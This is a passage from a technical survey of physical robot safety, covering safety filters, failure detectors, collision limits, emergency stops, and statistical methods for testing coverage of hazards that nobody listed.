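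These conditions were favourable because the rooms were static, the simulated sensors had no noise, and the user gave every instruction at the start. Feng and colleagues do not formally guarantee that the filter can always keep the robot safe, since it looks only a short time ahead and samples commands at random. They argue that this matters little for a robot that can brake within a few steps. Spoken instructions also require a user to be there, notice the hazard and mention it, so they can usefully supplement rules inferred from images but cannot replace them.

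### Showing the robot what must not happen

A user may find it easier to show a bad outcome than to describe it. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that takes a picture as its constraint. For example, when a Franka arm sweeps chocolates across a table with a brush, the picture shows chocolates where the user doesn't want them.

AnySafe is a latent safety filter, meaning that it works with a neural network's compressed representation of the camera image instead of object positions. The network is a world model, which predicts how each action will change that representation. A second network compares the current representation with the representation of the user's picture of the forbidden outcome, and the robot must keep the two sufficiently different. During training, any image in the world model's data can serve as the forbidden outcome, so the filter learns to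 avoid whichever one the user later picks.

The designer sets the threshold for "sufficiently different" using conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs examples with known answers. Suppose people have labelled 99 pairs of images as showing the same failure. To catch at least 90% of such failures, the program ranks the pairs from most to least similar and uses the similarity of the 90th pair as the threshold. The 90% guarantee holds on average for new pairs from the same source. It covers the comparison of images, but not the filter's prediction of whether the robot can still avoid the failure.

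In a simulated driving task, AnySafe kept the car out of the forbidden area in 92.4% of runs, about the same as a filter trained for a single area (90.8%). On the Franka arm, the researchers replayed 30 recorded sweeps that had pushed the chocolates towards forbidden areas. With AnySafe, the chocolates were too close to the area less than 2% of the time. One forbidden area lay between two of the areas used to train the fixed filters, and AnySafe flagged it but none of the fixed filters did.

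Agrawal and colleagues recorded 1,300 sweeps at this task to train the world model, and they acknowledge that AnySafe can adapt only to images seen during that training. If someone put a glass of water on the table, a picture of the glass tipped over would probably not work as a constraint.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, replaced the picture with a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". They trained one network to judge, from the camera images and the sentence, whether an action would lead to a violation. In 50 simulated scenes where an arm had to move a block, the filter cut the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 6%.

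Poor vision is only part of the reason, since collisions in the block task stayed at 46% when the filter received exact object positions. When the controller aimed the arm straight at the forbidden object, the filter failed to prevent a collision in 52% of runs with unfamiliar objects, compared with 26% with familiar ones. Tabbara and colleagues say the filter does not guarantee that the robot will obey the sentence.

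The researchers also tested whether a VLM could supply the training labels by judging from an image whether the robot had already disturbed a forbidden object. The best of 11 models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the violations and correctly judged 95.2% of the images without one. Several models almost always answered that nothing was wrong. The researchers therefore took their labels from the simulator, which a designer cannot do for a real kitchen.

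### A slow model beside a fast filter

A designer can also let the VLM adjust only how cautiously the robot approaches obstacles, leaving the constraints themselves unchanged. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) describes AlphaAdj, a system of this kind for wheeled robots. Its geometric filter runs 60 times a second whether or not the VLM has responded. The VLM receives the camera image and scores from 0 to 1 how strongly the robot should yield to what the image shows.

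The score changes the filter's gain $\alpha$, the number that limits how fast the robot may use up its safety margin. Distance and speed set an upper limit on the gain, and the VLM can only reduce it from there. For a robot moving at 0.5 m/s with at least 1.5 m of clearance, the limit is 0.30 per second. The VLM scored a cardboard box at 0.36, which would reduce the gain to about 0.22, and a person at 0.51, which would reduce it to about 0.14. If the latest score is more than 1.8 seconds old, the filter uses the upper limit instead.

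Each answer takes 0.158 seconds on average, so a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels about 8 cm in that time. AlphaAdj saves time by using a model with only 7 billion parameters and by reading the score from the probabilities the model assigns to each digit, instead of generating a full response.

In simulation, a robot using AlphaAdj kept 1.55 m from a person and 1.14 m from a harmless object in the same place. Three filters without a VLM kept the same distance from both. The extra space helped when the person walked across the robot's path. The geometric filter alone collided at walking speeds from 0.7 to 0.9 m/s, while AlphaAdj avoided contact up to 0.85 m/s. In every trial in a cluttered warehouse where the person suddenly started to move, AlphaAdj avoided a collision and the other three filters collided. Chen and Chandra do not say how many trials they ran, and they chose some of their other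 examples from a larger set because AlphaAdj succeeded where the alternatives failed. They also ran the system on a real robot but report no success rate.

In AlphaAdj, a wrong or late VLM score cannot remove a collision constraint. CORE lacks this protection for ordinary obstacles, because tables and trash cans enter its map through the VLM's NEAR rules. A designer could add a geometric filter that runs independently of CORE, so the robot would still stop in front of a table that the VLM overlooked.

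However, AlphaAdj cannot create a constraint. It would give a wet-floor sign more room if the sign were already among the filter's obstacles, but it would not mark the gap between two cones as off-limits. If there were a puddle but no sign, the filter would have no obstacle there, and the robot would drive through the water even if the VLM gave the scene the highest possible score.

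## Handling objects and events that no constraint covers

The filters described so far can protect an object only if a person, a sensor or a model has detected it before the robot reaches it. To protect undetected objects, designers can make the robot keep out of space it hasn't seen, slow down when a scene looks unfamiliar, and stop when it unexpectedly bumps into something.

### Staying out of unseen space

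Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, programmed a wheeled robot to treat every place it had not yet seen as an obstacle. At the start of one simulation, only the area within 1.5 m of the robot was marked as clear, so the rest of the building counted as solid. The safe set was computed with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the method behind Santos and colleagues' filter, and a safety controller took over from the planner when the robot reached the edge of that set.

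The safe set grows as the camera reveals more clear floor. If nothing in the building moves, new images never shrink the set, so an out-of-date set is still safe, though more restrictive than necessary. Slow computation then delays the robot but does not make it less safe. In one simulation, a full recomputation took 46 seconds on average. Updating only the states affected by new images took 0.6 seconds and wrongly excluded about 0.5% of states.

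In a simulated building, a learned planner drove the robot into a door that blocked most of its view. With the safety controller, the robot turned in place to see more before going through the doorway. A physical TurtleBot using the same planner hit a chair when the planner ran alone and reached the goal when the safety controller could intervene. These runs demonstrate the method but are too few to measure its reliability.

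The same idea gives a simple speed limit. A robot must be able to stop within the distance $d$ that it can see to be clear:

$$vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d ,$$

where $v$ is its speed, $T$ is the delay before it brakes and $a$ is its deceleration. With 2 m of clear view, a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s², the condition becomes $0.3v + v^2/3 \le 2$, and the limit is about 2.0 m/s. At a corner where the robot can see only 0.5 m ahead, the limit falls to about 0.85 m/s.

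This calculation assumes that whatever is out of sight stays still, as Bajcsy and colleagues do. If a person might walk out towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot must also allow for the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes. With 2 m of clear view, the speed limit is then about 1.2 m/s.

Bajcsy and colleagues also assume perfect sensing within the camera's range. They mapped the room before the TurtleBot trial and gave the safety controller each part of the map as it came into the camera's view, which avoided real-time mapping errors. If a robot's depth camera fails to detect a transparent drinking glass, the robot would mark the space as clear and drive or reach into it.

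A robot arm could use the same rule to avoid a cup hidden behind a cereal box. But every object on a table hides some space behind it, including the object the robot has to pick up. If the camera is fixed and the gripper has to put a finger behind the cereal box, the rule forbids the grasp, and the robot may never finish the job. A robot that can move its camera can look behind the box first.

A designer could compromise by letting the arm enter hidden space very slowly and stop on contact. This would work with a bag of flour behind the box, but perhaps not with a wine glass.

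### Noticing that a scene is unfamiliar

A robot can also compare what its camera shows with records of ordinary operation. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes a program called FIDeL that does this in three stages.

The first is a statistical detector, which measures how far an image departs from the records. A neural network divides each image into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, called features. From a few dozen successful demonstrations, FIDeL stores the mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$ of every feature $f$ at each moment of the task. While the robot works, the program measures how unusual a patch with features $\phi_f$ is:

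$$c = \sqrt{\sum_f \Big(\frac{\phi_f-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}\Big)^2} .$$

For every stored moment, FIDeL matches the patches of the current image to those in memory so that the total difference is as small as possible. It measures differences in standard deviations, so if a feature is normally 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 contributes three standard deviations. The best match across all stored moments gives the anomaly score, so a robot doesn't trigger an alarm merely because it works more slowly than the demonstrator.

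FIDeL then sets a threshold by conformal prediction, the method AnySafe uses to compare pictures. It measures how much the scores vary in demonstrations it did not use to build the memory, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of ordinary runs should exceed it. This controls false alarms as long as future runs resemble the demonstrations, but it does not limit how many real dangers the detector misses.

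A harmless event, such as a person walking past in the background, can change more pixels than a dangerous one, such as a tea towel on a hot stove. So FIDeL adds a semantic filter, in which a vision-language model classifies the change as harmless or a failure. The model receives a description of the task, the current image, a normal image from the same stage and a map of the most unusual patches.

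Rolland and colleagues tested FIDeL's anomaly score on BotFails, their collection of ten household and industrial tasks, and on a separate soldering task. On BotFails, the score reached an AUROC of 70.5%, meaning that a randomly chosen anomalous moment scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one 70.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the best earlier method reached 65.2%. On the soldering task, the score reached 86.7%. In the soldering run they illustrate, the semantic filter removed false alarms but also dismissed a few real failures.

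Other detectors monitor the relations between objects. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes one that flagged a misplaced cup even though the arm's motion looked normal. On BotFails, it scored 0.811 on a measure that combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that are correct, compared with 0.442 for the strongest baseline. This measure covers all thresholds, so it doesn't give the error rate at the one threshold a designer has to choose.

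General-purpose failure detectors are often not much better than guessing. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five on the π0.5 policy, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of failures and successes identified correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 on this measure, and the detectors scored 0.54 to 0.64 on tasks they had seen before and 0.55 to 0.70 on new ones.

Even these figures can overstate a detector's performance. Under the definitions in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a failed run counts as detected if the detector raises a warning at any point, even after the glass has broken. The work therefore reports detection time separately.

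### False alarms and the choice of response

Suppose a home robot does 1,000 tasks, five of which are dangerous. A detector that catches 70% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe tasks gives three or four correct alarms and about 50 false ones. An owner who has to check the robot after every alarm may soon switch the detector off. *RAPT* (2026), which studies humanoid robots, allows false alarms in 0.5% of episodes. At that limit, several detectors that otherwise distinguished normal from abnormal runs reasonably well caught far fewer real problems.

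The robot also has to choose a response without knowing what is wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a detector could identify the type of failure at its first alarm. On a real robot, three versions of the detector were right 54% to 57% of the time on familiar tasks but 13% to 22% of the time on unfamiliar ones, which is about as often as guessing among the five types.

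Slowing down is often a sensible first response, because it gives the robot time to look again or ask someone. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes AESOP, a planner that uses this time. A designer lists several fallbacks beforehand, such as places where a drone could land. When a fast detector raises an alarm, AESOP keeps those fallbacks within reach while a language model chooses between them, which usually slows the robot. If at least one fallback is reachable at the start and the language model returns its choice within a fixed time, AESOP provably brings the robot to the chosen fallback.

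The proof doesn't show that the chosen fallback is safe. If the designer listed a landing site that now has people on it, the drone could reach it as planned and hurt someone.

### Detecting contact

A robot that hits something its cameras missed can still detect the collision from its joints. Many arms do this with a momentum observer, which compares the joints' expected momentum with their actual momentum. Alessandro De Luca and colleagues applied this method to a lightweight arm at the German Aerospace Center in 2006.

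The motion of an arm with joint angles $q$ follows

$$M(q)\,\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q + g(q) = \tau + \tau_{\text{ext}} .$$

Here $M$ describes how the arm's mass is distributed, $C$ accounts for forces that depend on speed, and $g$ is the torque due to gravity. The motors supply the torque $\tau$, and external contact adds $\tau_{\text{ext}}$. Solving this equation for $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ requires the joint accelerations $\ddot q$. Most arms don't measure these, and calculating them from joint positions amplifies noise.

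Momentum avoids this problem because it depends only on speed. The joint momentum is $p = M\dot q$. For the usual choice of $C$, the mass matrix changes at the rate $\dot M = C + C^{\top}$, so differentiating $p$ gives

$$\dot p = \tau + C^{\top}\dot q - g + \tau_{\text{ext}} .$$

The program knows every term on the right except the last. It adds up the known terms over time and compares the total with the measured momentum:

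$$r(t) = K\Big[\,p(t) - p(0) - \int_0^t \big(\tau + C^{\top}\dot q - g + r\big)\,ds\Big] .$$

The result $r$ is called the residual. Differentiating once more gives $\dot r = K(\tau_{\text{ext}} - r)$, so the residual follows the contact torque with a delay of about $1/K$. When the residual exceeds a threshold, the robot treats the torque as a sign of a collision.

Suppose the gripper is 0.6 m from a joint and pushes against a cupboard with 10 N, which produces a torque of 6 N·m. With $K = 25$ per second and a threshold of 3 N·m, the observer detects the contact after 28 milliseconds. A gripper moving at 0.6 m/s travels up to 1.7 cm in that time, and further before it stops.

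A wine glass is harder to detect. If it weighs 200 g and has a base with a radius of 3.5 cm, a sideways push 12 cm above the table tips it over at

$$F = \frac{0.2 \times 9.81 \times 0.035}{0.12} \approx 0.57\ \text{N} .$$

At the joint this is only 0.34 N·m, so the glass falls without triggering an alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 N·m might detect the push, but would also trigger an alarm whenever the robot held an object about 50 g heavier than expected. Friction in the joints causes similar errors. Touch sensors on the gripper could detect a lighter push, though only where the designer has fitted them.

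### What contact limits protect

Collision detection helps protect people, who can withstand a bump better than fragile objects such as wine glasses can. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, sets limits for contact between people and industrial robots that work beside them. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated its guidance.

The limits depend on the part of the body. The force limit is 140 N if the robot traps a person's hand or presses against their chest, and 65 N for the face. When the person can move away freely, a brief impact may reach twice the limit for most parts of the body, but not for the face or skull. Separate pressure limits range from about 110 to 300 N/cm². They matter for sharp edges, because 140 N on half a square centimetre is 280 N/cm², well above the limits for the chest.

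Designers can turn a force limit into a speed limit. If the body acts like a spring with stiffness $k$, the maximum speed is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \Big(\frac{1}{m_H}+\frac{1}{m_R}\Big)^{-1},$$

where $m_H$ and $m_R$ are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. If the arm has an effective mass of 7 kg and the brief-impact limit is 280 N, it may move at about 0.73 m/s. ISO 10218 also has a fixed limit of 0.25 m/s for when a technician operates the robot by hand at close range in its reduced-speed mode.

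These limits come from tests that measured when adult volunteers began to feel pain, so they may be too high for a toddler. Keeping impacts gentle also doesn't protect anyone from a knife or hot coffee in the gripper. The limits don't protect property either. The wine glass tips over at less than 1% of the force the specification allows against a hand.

### When stopping is unsafe

Many robots stop when they detect a collision or an unfamiliar scene. Stopping works for an arm that is bolted to a table and holding nothing, but it can hurt someone if the robot is carrying hot coffee or balancing on two legs.

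Tsai and colleagues argue that a household robot's protection must be both valid and viable. It is valid if the active constraints match the real safety requirement in the present situation, and viable if the robot can still satisfy them. If the robot overlooks a cord around a pitcher, its protection is invalid. If it recognises a person in its way but can no longer stop without throwing coffee on them, its protection is no longer viable.

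Correcting a robot's safety constraints can remove its fallback. Suppose a robot carrying a hot pan plans to set it on the nearest worktop if anything goes wrong. It then notices a child's hand on that worktop and adds a constraint against putting the pan there. The constraints now account for the hand, but the robot has lost its fallback and would have to find another place for the pan before it needs one.

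Refusing or abandoning a task is not enough to handle an object or event that no constraint covers. If a robot gives up a delivery while holding a full cup, Tsai and colleagues would have it put the cup down safely first, and would count the unfinished delivery as a safe outcome. They expect more capable models to help, but argue that a robot will still need a safe response whenever it reaches the limits of its abilities. Work on emergency stops supports their point.

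*Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) presents a program for emergency stops when a robot arm is carrying an open container of water. The program models the water as a pendulum swinging inside the container. Twenty times a second, it plans two seconds of braking that would stop the arm quickly without tilting the water's surface too far. A faster loop sends the first command of the latest plan to the motors, so an emergency stop can begin at once.

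In a test, a Franka arm carried an 80 mm wide cylinder holding water 60 mm deep, with a limit of 5° between the water's surface and its normal position. From about 0.5 m/s, a stop that took the water's motion into account lasted 0.99 seconds and tilted the surface by 5.0°. A stop that limited jerk but didn't model the water lasted 0.72 seconds and tilted it by 26.4°. The water would rise at the side by about 3.5 mm in the first stop and 20 mm in the second. If the water's resting level were 1 cm below the rim, only the second stop would cause a spill.

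The gentler stop isn't always slower. Stopping from another point in the motion took about 0.7 seconds with both methods, but the water tilted by 5.7° with the new method and 8.9° with the other. The new method exceeded the 5° limit by at most 1.2°, except when Hynninen and Kyrki deliberately gave the program a wrong model of the water.

The program assumes that the water is level with the container when the stop begins, that the container has a simple shape and that the arm may move in any direction. On a crowded table, the stopping motion could knock over a glass that no constraint covers.

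A robot that needs longer to stop has to start braking earlier or move more slowly. If a wheeled robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s² instead of 1.5 m/s² because it is carrying a full cup, its speed limit with 2 m of clear view drops from 2.0 to about 1.3 m/s. The robot therefore has to identify what it is carrying before it needs to stop.

### Stopping a humanoid

Cutting the power to a two-legged robot can make it fall on someone. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore trains a network to predict whether a particular stopping controller can bring the robot safely to rest from its current state.

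*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) combines two such predictions. One network estimates the probability that the robot will stop without falling, and the other estimates how close the robot is to a state from which it can't recover. The robot tries to stop upright only if both networks' predictions have been favorable for the last five readings, which cover about a tenth of a second. Otherwise, its joints go into damping mode, which resists movement as the robot falls.

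In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from human motions it had not seen in training. Its success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s.

The decision about when to stop was less reliable. In states like those in training, the rule wrongly approved 31 of 797 stops that ended in failure, or 3.89%. On the unfamiliar motions, the combined predictions wrongly approved 18.5% of such stops. The 3.89% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the rule would work during a new activity.

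The rule can also make the robot fall unnecessarily. On the familiar states, it rejected 2,257 stops, 1,491 of which would have succeeded. This may be reasonable if a failed attempt to stay upright does much more damage than a controlled fall, but Long and colleagues use only a simple damping fall and don't compare the damage. Near a small child, a robot that falls unnecessarily could be more dangerous than one that risks a failed stop.

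The researchers also ran 150 trials on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. Stops failed in 28 of 30 trials of the most difficult motion and in one to three of 30 for each of the three easiest. For the remaining motion, the paper gives two inconsistent figures, one failure in 30 and a failure rate of 50%. The researchers did not record the robot's pose, so they inferred falls from the networks' own outputs. The trials are therefore weak evidence that the predictions were right.

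The designer of any robot has to prepare a fallback for each kind of load and test each one separately. An arm might brake hard when empty, use the spill-free stop with an open cup, and lower a heavy pan onto a surface it has already checked. When the filter finds no safe command, the software must never send the policy's original command, although Agarwal and Raghunathan's software does so.

### Reducing the harm from unavoidable failures

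Sometimes no fallback works, as when a gripper loses power and drops what it is holding. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) ask how a robot can move so that such a failure does less damage. They define a failure's impact as its probability of causing harm multiplied by the severity of that harm.

At each point along a path, their program considers the robot's body, the object it is carrying and any contents of that object. For each of these parts $r_j$ and each surrounding object or person $e_i$, it estimates the probability $P_t$ that a failure at that moment would make them collide. The planner then minimises

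$$\sum_t\Big[V(x_t,x_{t-1}) + w\sum_{i,j} P_t(x_t,e_i,r_j\mid \text{failure})\,S(e_i,r_j)\Big] ,$$

where $V$ is the cost of moving between the states $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, $S$ is the severity, and $w$ determines how much the planner values safety over short motions. A robot carrying hot water down a hallway would hold the bottle on the side away from a person, even if the path on the other side were free of collisions.

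The program estimates $P_t$ for a dropped object by drawing boxes around the object and everything below it, then calculating how much the boxes overlap when seen from above. Nguyen and colleagues compared four paths for a simulated Franka arm that had to place one object on top of another. They gave fragile objects a severity of 10 and ordinary ones 2. They simulated each path 60 times, with a 25% chance of dropping the object, so each path had about 15 drops.

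| Path | Motion cost | Predicted impact | Observed impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

The predictions correctly identified the safest and most dangerous paths. But the observed impact was about 10 times the prediction on path 1 and about 13 times on path 2. The overlap calculation ignores that dropped objects can bounce or roll, which could explain part of the gap. Chance could also explain part of it, because there were so few drops.

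The error would change the robot's choice. With $w=1$, a planner would choose path 2, which has the lowest predicted total cost, although its observed impact was about 20 times that of path 4. With the observed figures, path 3 would be the best choice. Nguyen and colleagues present the method as a way to assess paths and have not yet built it into a planner.

Their calculation also assumes that the robot has a model of every object nearby, including how fragile it is. An unmodelled glass adds nothing to the sum, so the planner might carry a heavy pot straight over it. A designer can reduce some harm without this information, for example by having the robot carry things low. A pot dropped from 10 cm hits whatever is below with a fifth of the energy it would have from 50 cm. But carrying things low may bring them closer to other objects on the table, so this works best where the table is clear.

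### Water over the laptop again

None of this reliably protects a laptop from a cup of water that the robot carries above it. The space over the keyboard is in full view and empty, so the robot is allowed to enter it. The arm touches nothing, so the momentum observer raises no alarm. A spill-free stop makes an accident less likely, but the cup can still leak or slip from the gripper.

An anomaly detector might flag a cup carried above a laptop if its demonstrations never showed one there. But people often carry drinks across their desks, and if the demonstrators did so, the detector would treat the motion as normal. Nguyen and colleagues' method would favour a path around the laptop if someone had given water and laptops a high severity, but that person would then have supplied the missing rule. A vision-language model could also supply it if the robot used the model to check the scene before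 moving. If the robot called the model only when a statistical alarm flagged an unusual image, it would skip this check because the scene looks ordinary.

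## Testing for missing constraints and stating the guarantee

A robot with no constraint against carrying water over a laptop can do so and still pass every test of its safety filter. Evaluators therefore need to test separately whether the robot obeys its constraints (compliance) and whether those constraints include the hazards it will meet (coverage).

Most automatic testing checks whether the robot obeys the constraints it was given. In falsification, a program searches a simulator for conditions in which the robot breaks a constraint. For the gripper approaching a box, the program might vary the starting position, the sensor error and any force pushing on the arm, and keep the combinations that bring $h$ closest to zero. It would soon find that a steady push can use up the whole margin, but it would miss the unlisted glass because the simulator contains no glass. To test for that hazard,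 someone would have to add both the glass and a check for breaking it, which they could only do if they had already thought of the hazard.

### What ManiGuard measures

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, wrote safety rules for 200 simulated household tasks and checked whether robot policies obeyed them. The tasks fall into six families. In Clutter, for example, a Franka arm takes an object from among other tableware, and in Jar it closes a jar before carrying it. The rules use linear temporal logic, the notation in which Yang and colleagues wrote theirs. The rule for the jar is

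$$\big(\text{on}(\text{jar},\text{table})\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{closed}(\text{jar})\big)\ \wedge\ \mathsf{G}\ \text{intact}(\text{jar}) .$$

$\mathsf{G}$ means "always", and an intact jar is one that is upright and has not fallen. $\mathsf{W}$ means "weak until", so the jar must stay on the table until it is closed, but the robot doesn't have to close it. With an ordinary "until", a robot that did nothing would break the rule. A monitoring program checks each formula at every simulation step and records violations, but never intervenes.

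Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four policies on demonstrations that obeyed the rules. The best, π0.5, completed 31.8% of its runs and broke a rule in 17.5%. Across the four policies, 6% to 21% of successful runs included a violation.

Three policies without this fine-tuning had no violations in 78% to 83% of runs, but they completed almost no tasks. In half to four-fifths of those violation-free runs, the robot never touched an object relevant to the task. A low violation rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the tester also reports how often the robot engaged with the task.

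The researchers also tested whether stating the rule helps. They trained each of three policies separately with no safety clause in the instruction, with a clause in English, and with the formula. All versions learned from the same safe demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of runs without a violation, among runs in which the robot touched a relevant object.

| Task and policy | No clause | English | Formula |
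|---|---|---|---|
| Jar, π0.5 | 61.0 | 73.5 | 69.2 |
| Jar, GR00T N1.6 | 51.4 | 64.0 | 56.6 |
| Jar, SmolVLA | 30.3 | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| Stack, π0.5 | 69.7 | 61.5 | 62.7 |
| Stack, GR00T N1.6 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 40.5 |
| Stack, SmolVLA | 22.2 | 24.6 | 19.2 |

Stating the rule in the prompt helped all three policies in the jar task, and stating it in English helped more than giving it as a formula. Stating the rule had no consistent effect in Stack, where the robot has to take an object from a pile without toppling anything. Even in the jar task, π0.5 broke the rule in 20 of 78 runs with the English clause, compared with 30 of 78 without it, and completed slightly fewer runs safely (19 instead of 21). A clause in the prompt therefore can't replace a filter that enforces the rule.

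ManiGuard's violation rates also depend on how its programmers defined each term. A liquid counts as spilled only when more than 15% of it has left the container, so a robot that spills a tenth of a cup of coffee passes. An object counts as dropped only if it ends up near floor level. In another family of tasks, the robot must wipe a dirty container before pouring food into it, but the wiping is part of the task's goal, not its safety rule. A robot that poured food into the dirty container would fail the task but break no safety rule, as long as it didn't touch or drop the food.

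Peng and colleagues acknowledge that "safe" means only that the run broke none of the encoded rules. Their software can check whether an object passes over a forbidden zone, as the laptop rule requires, but none of the six released families uses that check.

Another benchmark, OopsieVerse, judges safety from simulated damage to objects. Such a benchmark could detect a broken glass even if nobody had written a rule about glasses, provided the simulator contained the glass and modelled how it breaks.

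### When the simulator and the real arm disagree

Peng and colleagues repeated some Clutter and Cabinet tests on a physical Franka arm. Simulation was good at ranking the policies. Across 12 combinations of policy and condition, the simulated and physical rates of safe success had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Violation rates had almost no correlation (0.09).

The gap between simulated and physical runs was widest in Clutter when the researchers changed the target's colour or moved the objects. The policies broke no rules in 90 simulated runs but broke a rule in 53 of 90 physical runs. With the original objects and positions, they broke a rule in 4 of 90 physical runs.

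Some of the gap may come from how the researchers scored the runs. A person judged the physical runs and might count a cup as dropped if it fell back onto the table and landed upright, while the simulator would not. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. But 53 violations against none is too large a gap to ignore, and a designer who relied on the simulation would have been badly misled about the real arm.

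### Testing for hazards nobody listed

Coverage tests need hazards that the designers did not have in mind when they built the system. The simplest way to get them is for a separate team to choose objects and arrangements and keep them secret until the designers have frozen the software. This suggestion adapts the machine-learning practice of holding back test data. The testers would record whether the robot caused harm and whether it had an adequate constraint for each hazard before approaching it, since a robot without the right constraint can still miss a glass by luck. Once the designers have seen the results, the team needs new hazards for the next test.

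Testing with familiar objects can make a system look much better than it is. When the arm headed straight for an object, Tabbara and colleagues' filter failed twice as often if the object was unfamiliar.

Paired scenes, such as Tsai and colleagues' two versions of the lamp and the pitcher, test whether the robot notices a particular relation. HazardArena, a simulated benchmark that Peng and colleagues discuss, also pairs safe and unsafe scenes. The tester should count a pair only if the robot acts correctly in both scenes. In 20 pairs, a robot that never moves the lamp would get every dangerous scene right and every harmless one wrong, so it would score zero.

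A tester can also delete one constraint and check whether another part of the system prevents the harm. Software engineers do something similar when they deliberately insert bugs to see whether their tests catch them. Using this method on a robot's constraint set is a suggestion, although Wilkinson and colleagues did something close to it when they switched off their filter's protection for held objects. A tester who deletes the constraint for a wine glass should use a plastic one, because the force that tips it over is probably too small for the momentum observer to detect. The observer may stop the arm in time if the deleted constraint is for a cupboard door. These tests identify the constraints that have no backup and therefore need the most careful checking.

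Deletion still starts from hazards that somebody listed. To estimate how many nobody has listed, two teams could write their lists separately and compare them. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards, so its 30 are probably about 60% of the total:

$$\frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50 .$$

Together the teams have found 46 hazards, which leaves about four undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to count animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many bugs remain undiscovered. It underestimates the number remaining if both teams tend to miss the same hazards, which is likely for something as odd as a cord around a pitcher.

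### How much a number of trials can show

If a robot violates a constraint with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest rate consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, a tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

After 60 clean trials, $p$ is 4.9%, so the true rate could still be almost one in 20. At that rate, a home robot that does 20 tasks a day would violate a constraint about once a day. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. The tester would need about 219,000 clean trials to support a claim of no more than one violation in ten years at 20 tasks a day.

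Repeating a scene adds less information than testing a new one. If the 60 trials are 12 scenes repeated five times each, and each scene always gives the same result, there are only 12 independent observations and the limit rises to 22%.

Small experiments can still compare two systems. Agarwal and Raghunathan's physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with their filter and 11 of 16 without it. If the episodes were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so the filter probably does reduce contacts. But the 95% confidence interval for the true rate with the filter is about 4% to 46%, so we can infer very little about how often contacts would occur in use.

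All these calculations apply only to the conditions the tester sampled. In ManiGuard's main simulated tests, the fine-tuned policies touched a relevant object in 2,994 Clutter runs and broke no rule in any of them. If the runs were independent, the formula would put the violation rate below about 0.1%. On the physical arm, with a recoloured target or moved objects, the violation rate was 59%. CORE's bound on missed hazards is also limited to the conditions sampled.

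### Estimating the hazards not yet seen

A log of past events gives some information about events of a kind that nobody has seen yet. Suppose a company's robots have logged 400 hazardous events, which its engineers have sorted into types such as "knocked over clear glass" and "dripped on electronics". If 12 types appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new type is

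$$\frac{f_1}{N} = \frac{12}{400} = 3\% ,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types seen once and $N$ is the number of events. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea.

To see why the estimate works, we can remove one event from the log and treat it as if it hasn't happened yet. It would be new only if its type doesn't appear among the other 399, which is true of 12 of the 400 events. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) notes that the estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a log with one event removed.

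The 3% refers to events, not tasks. If the 400 events came from 10,000 tasks, a new type of hazard would appear in about 0.12% of tasks. A robot doing 20 tasks a day would encounter one about every six weeks.

The estimate is also uncertain. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, compare their own method with an older upper bound that adds a fixed amount for a given number of events. At 95% confidence, the limit for the example is

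$$0.03 + (1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/0.05)}{400}} \approx 0.28 .$$

So the company could rule out a rate above 28%, but it couldn't claim to have shown that the rate is 3%.

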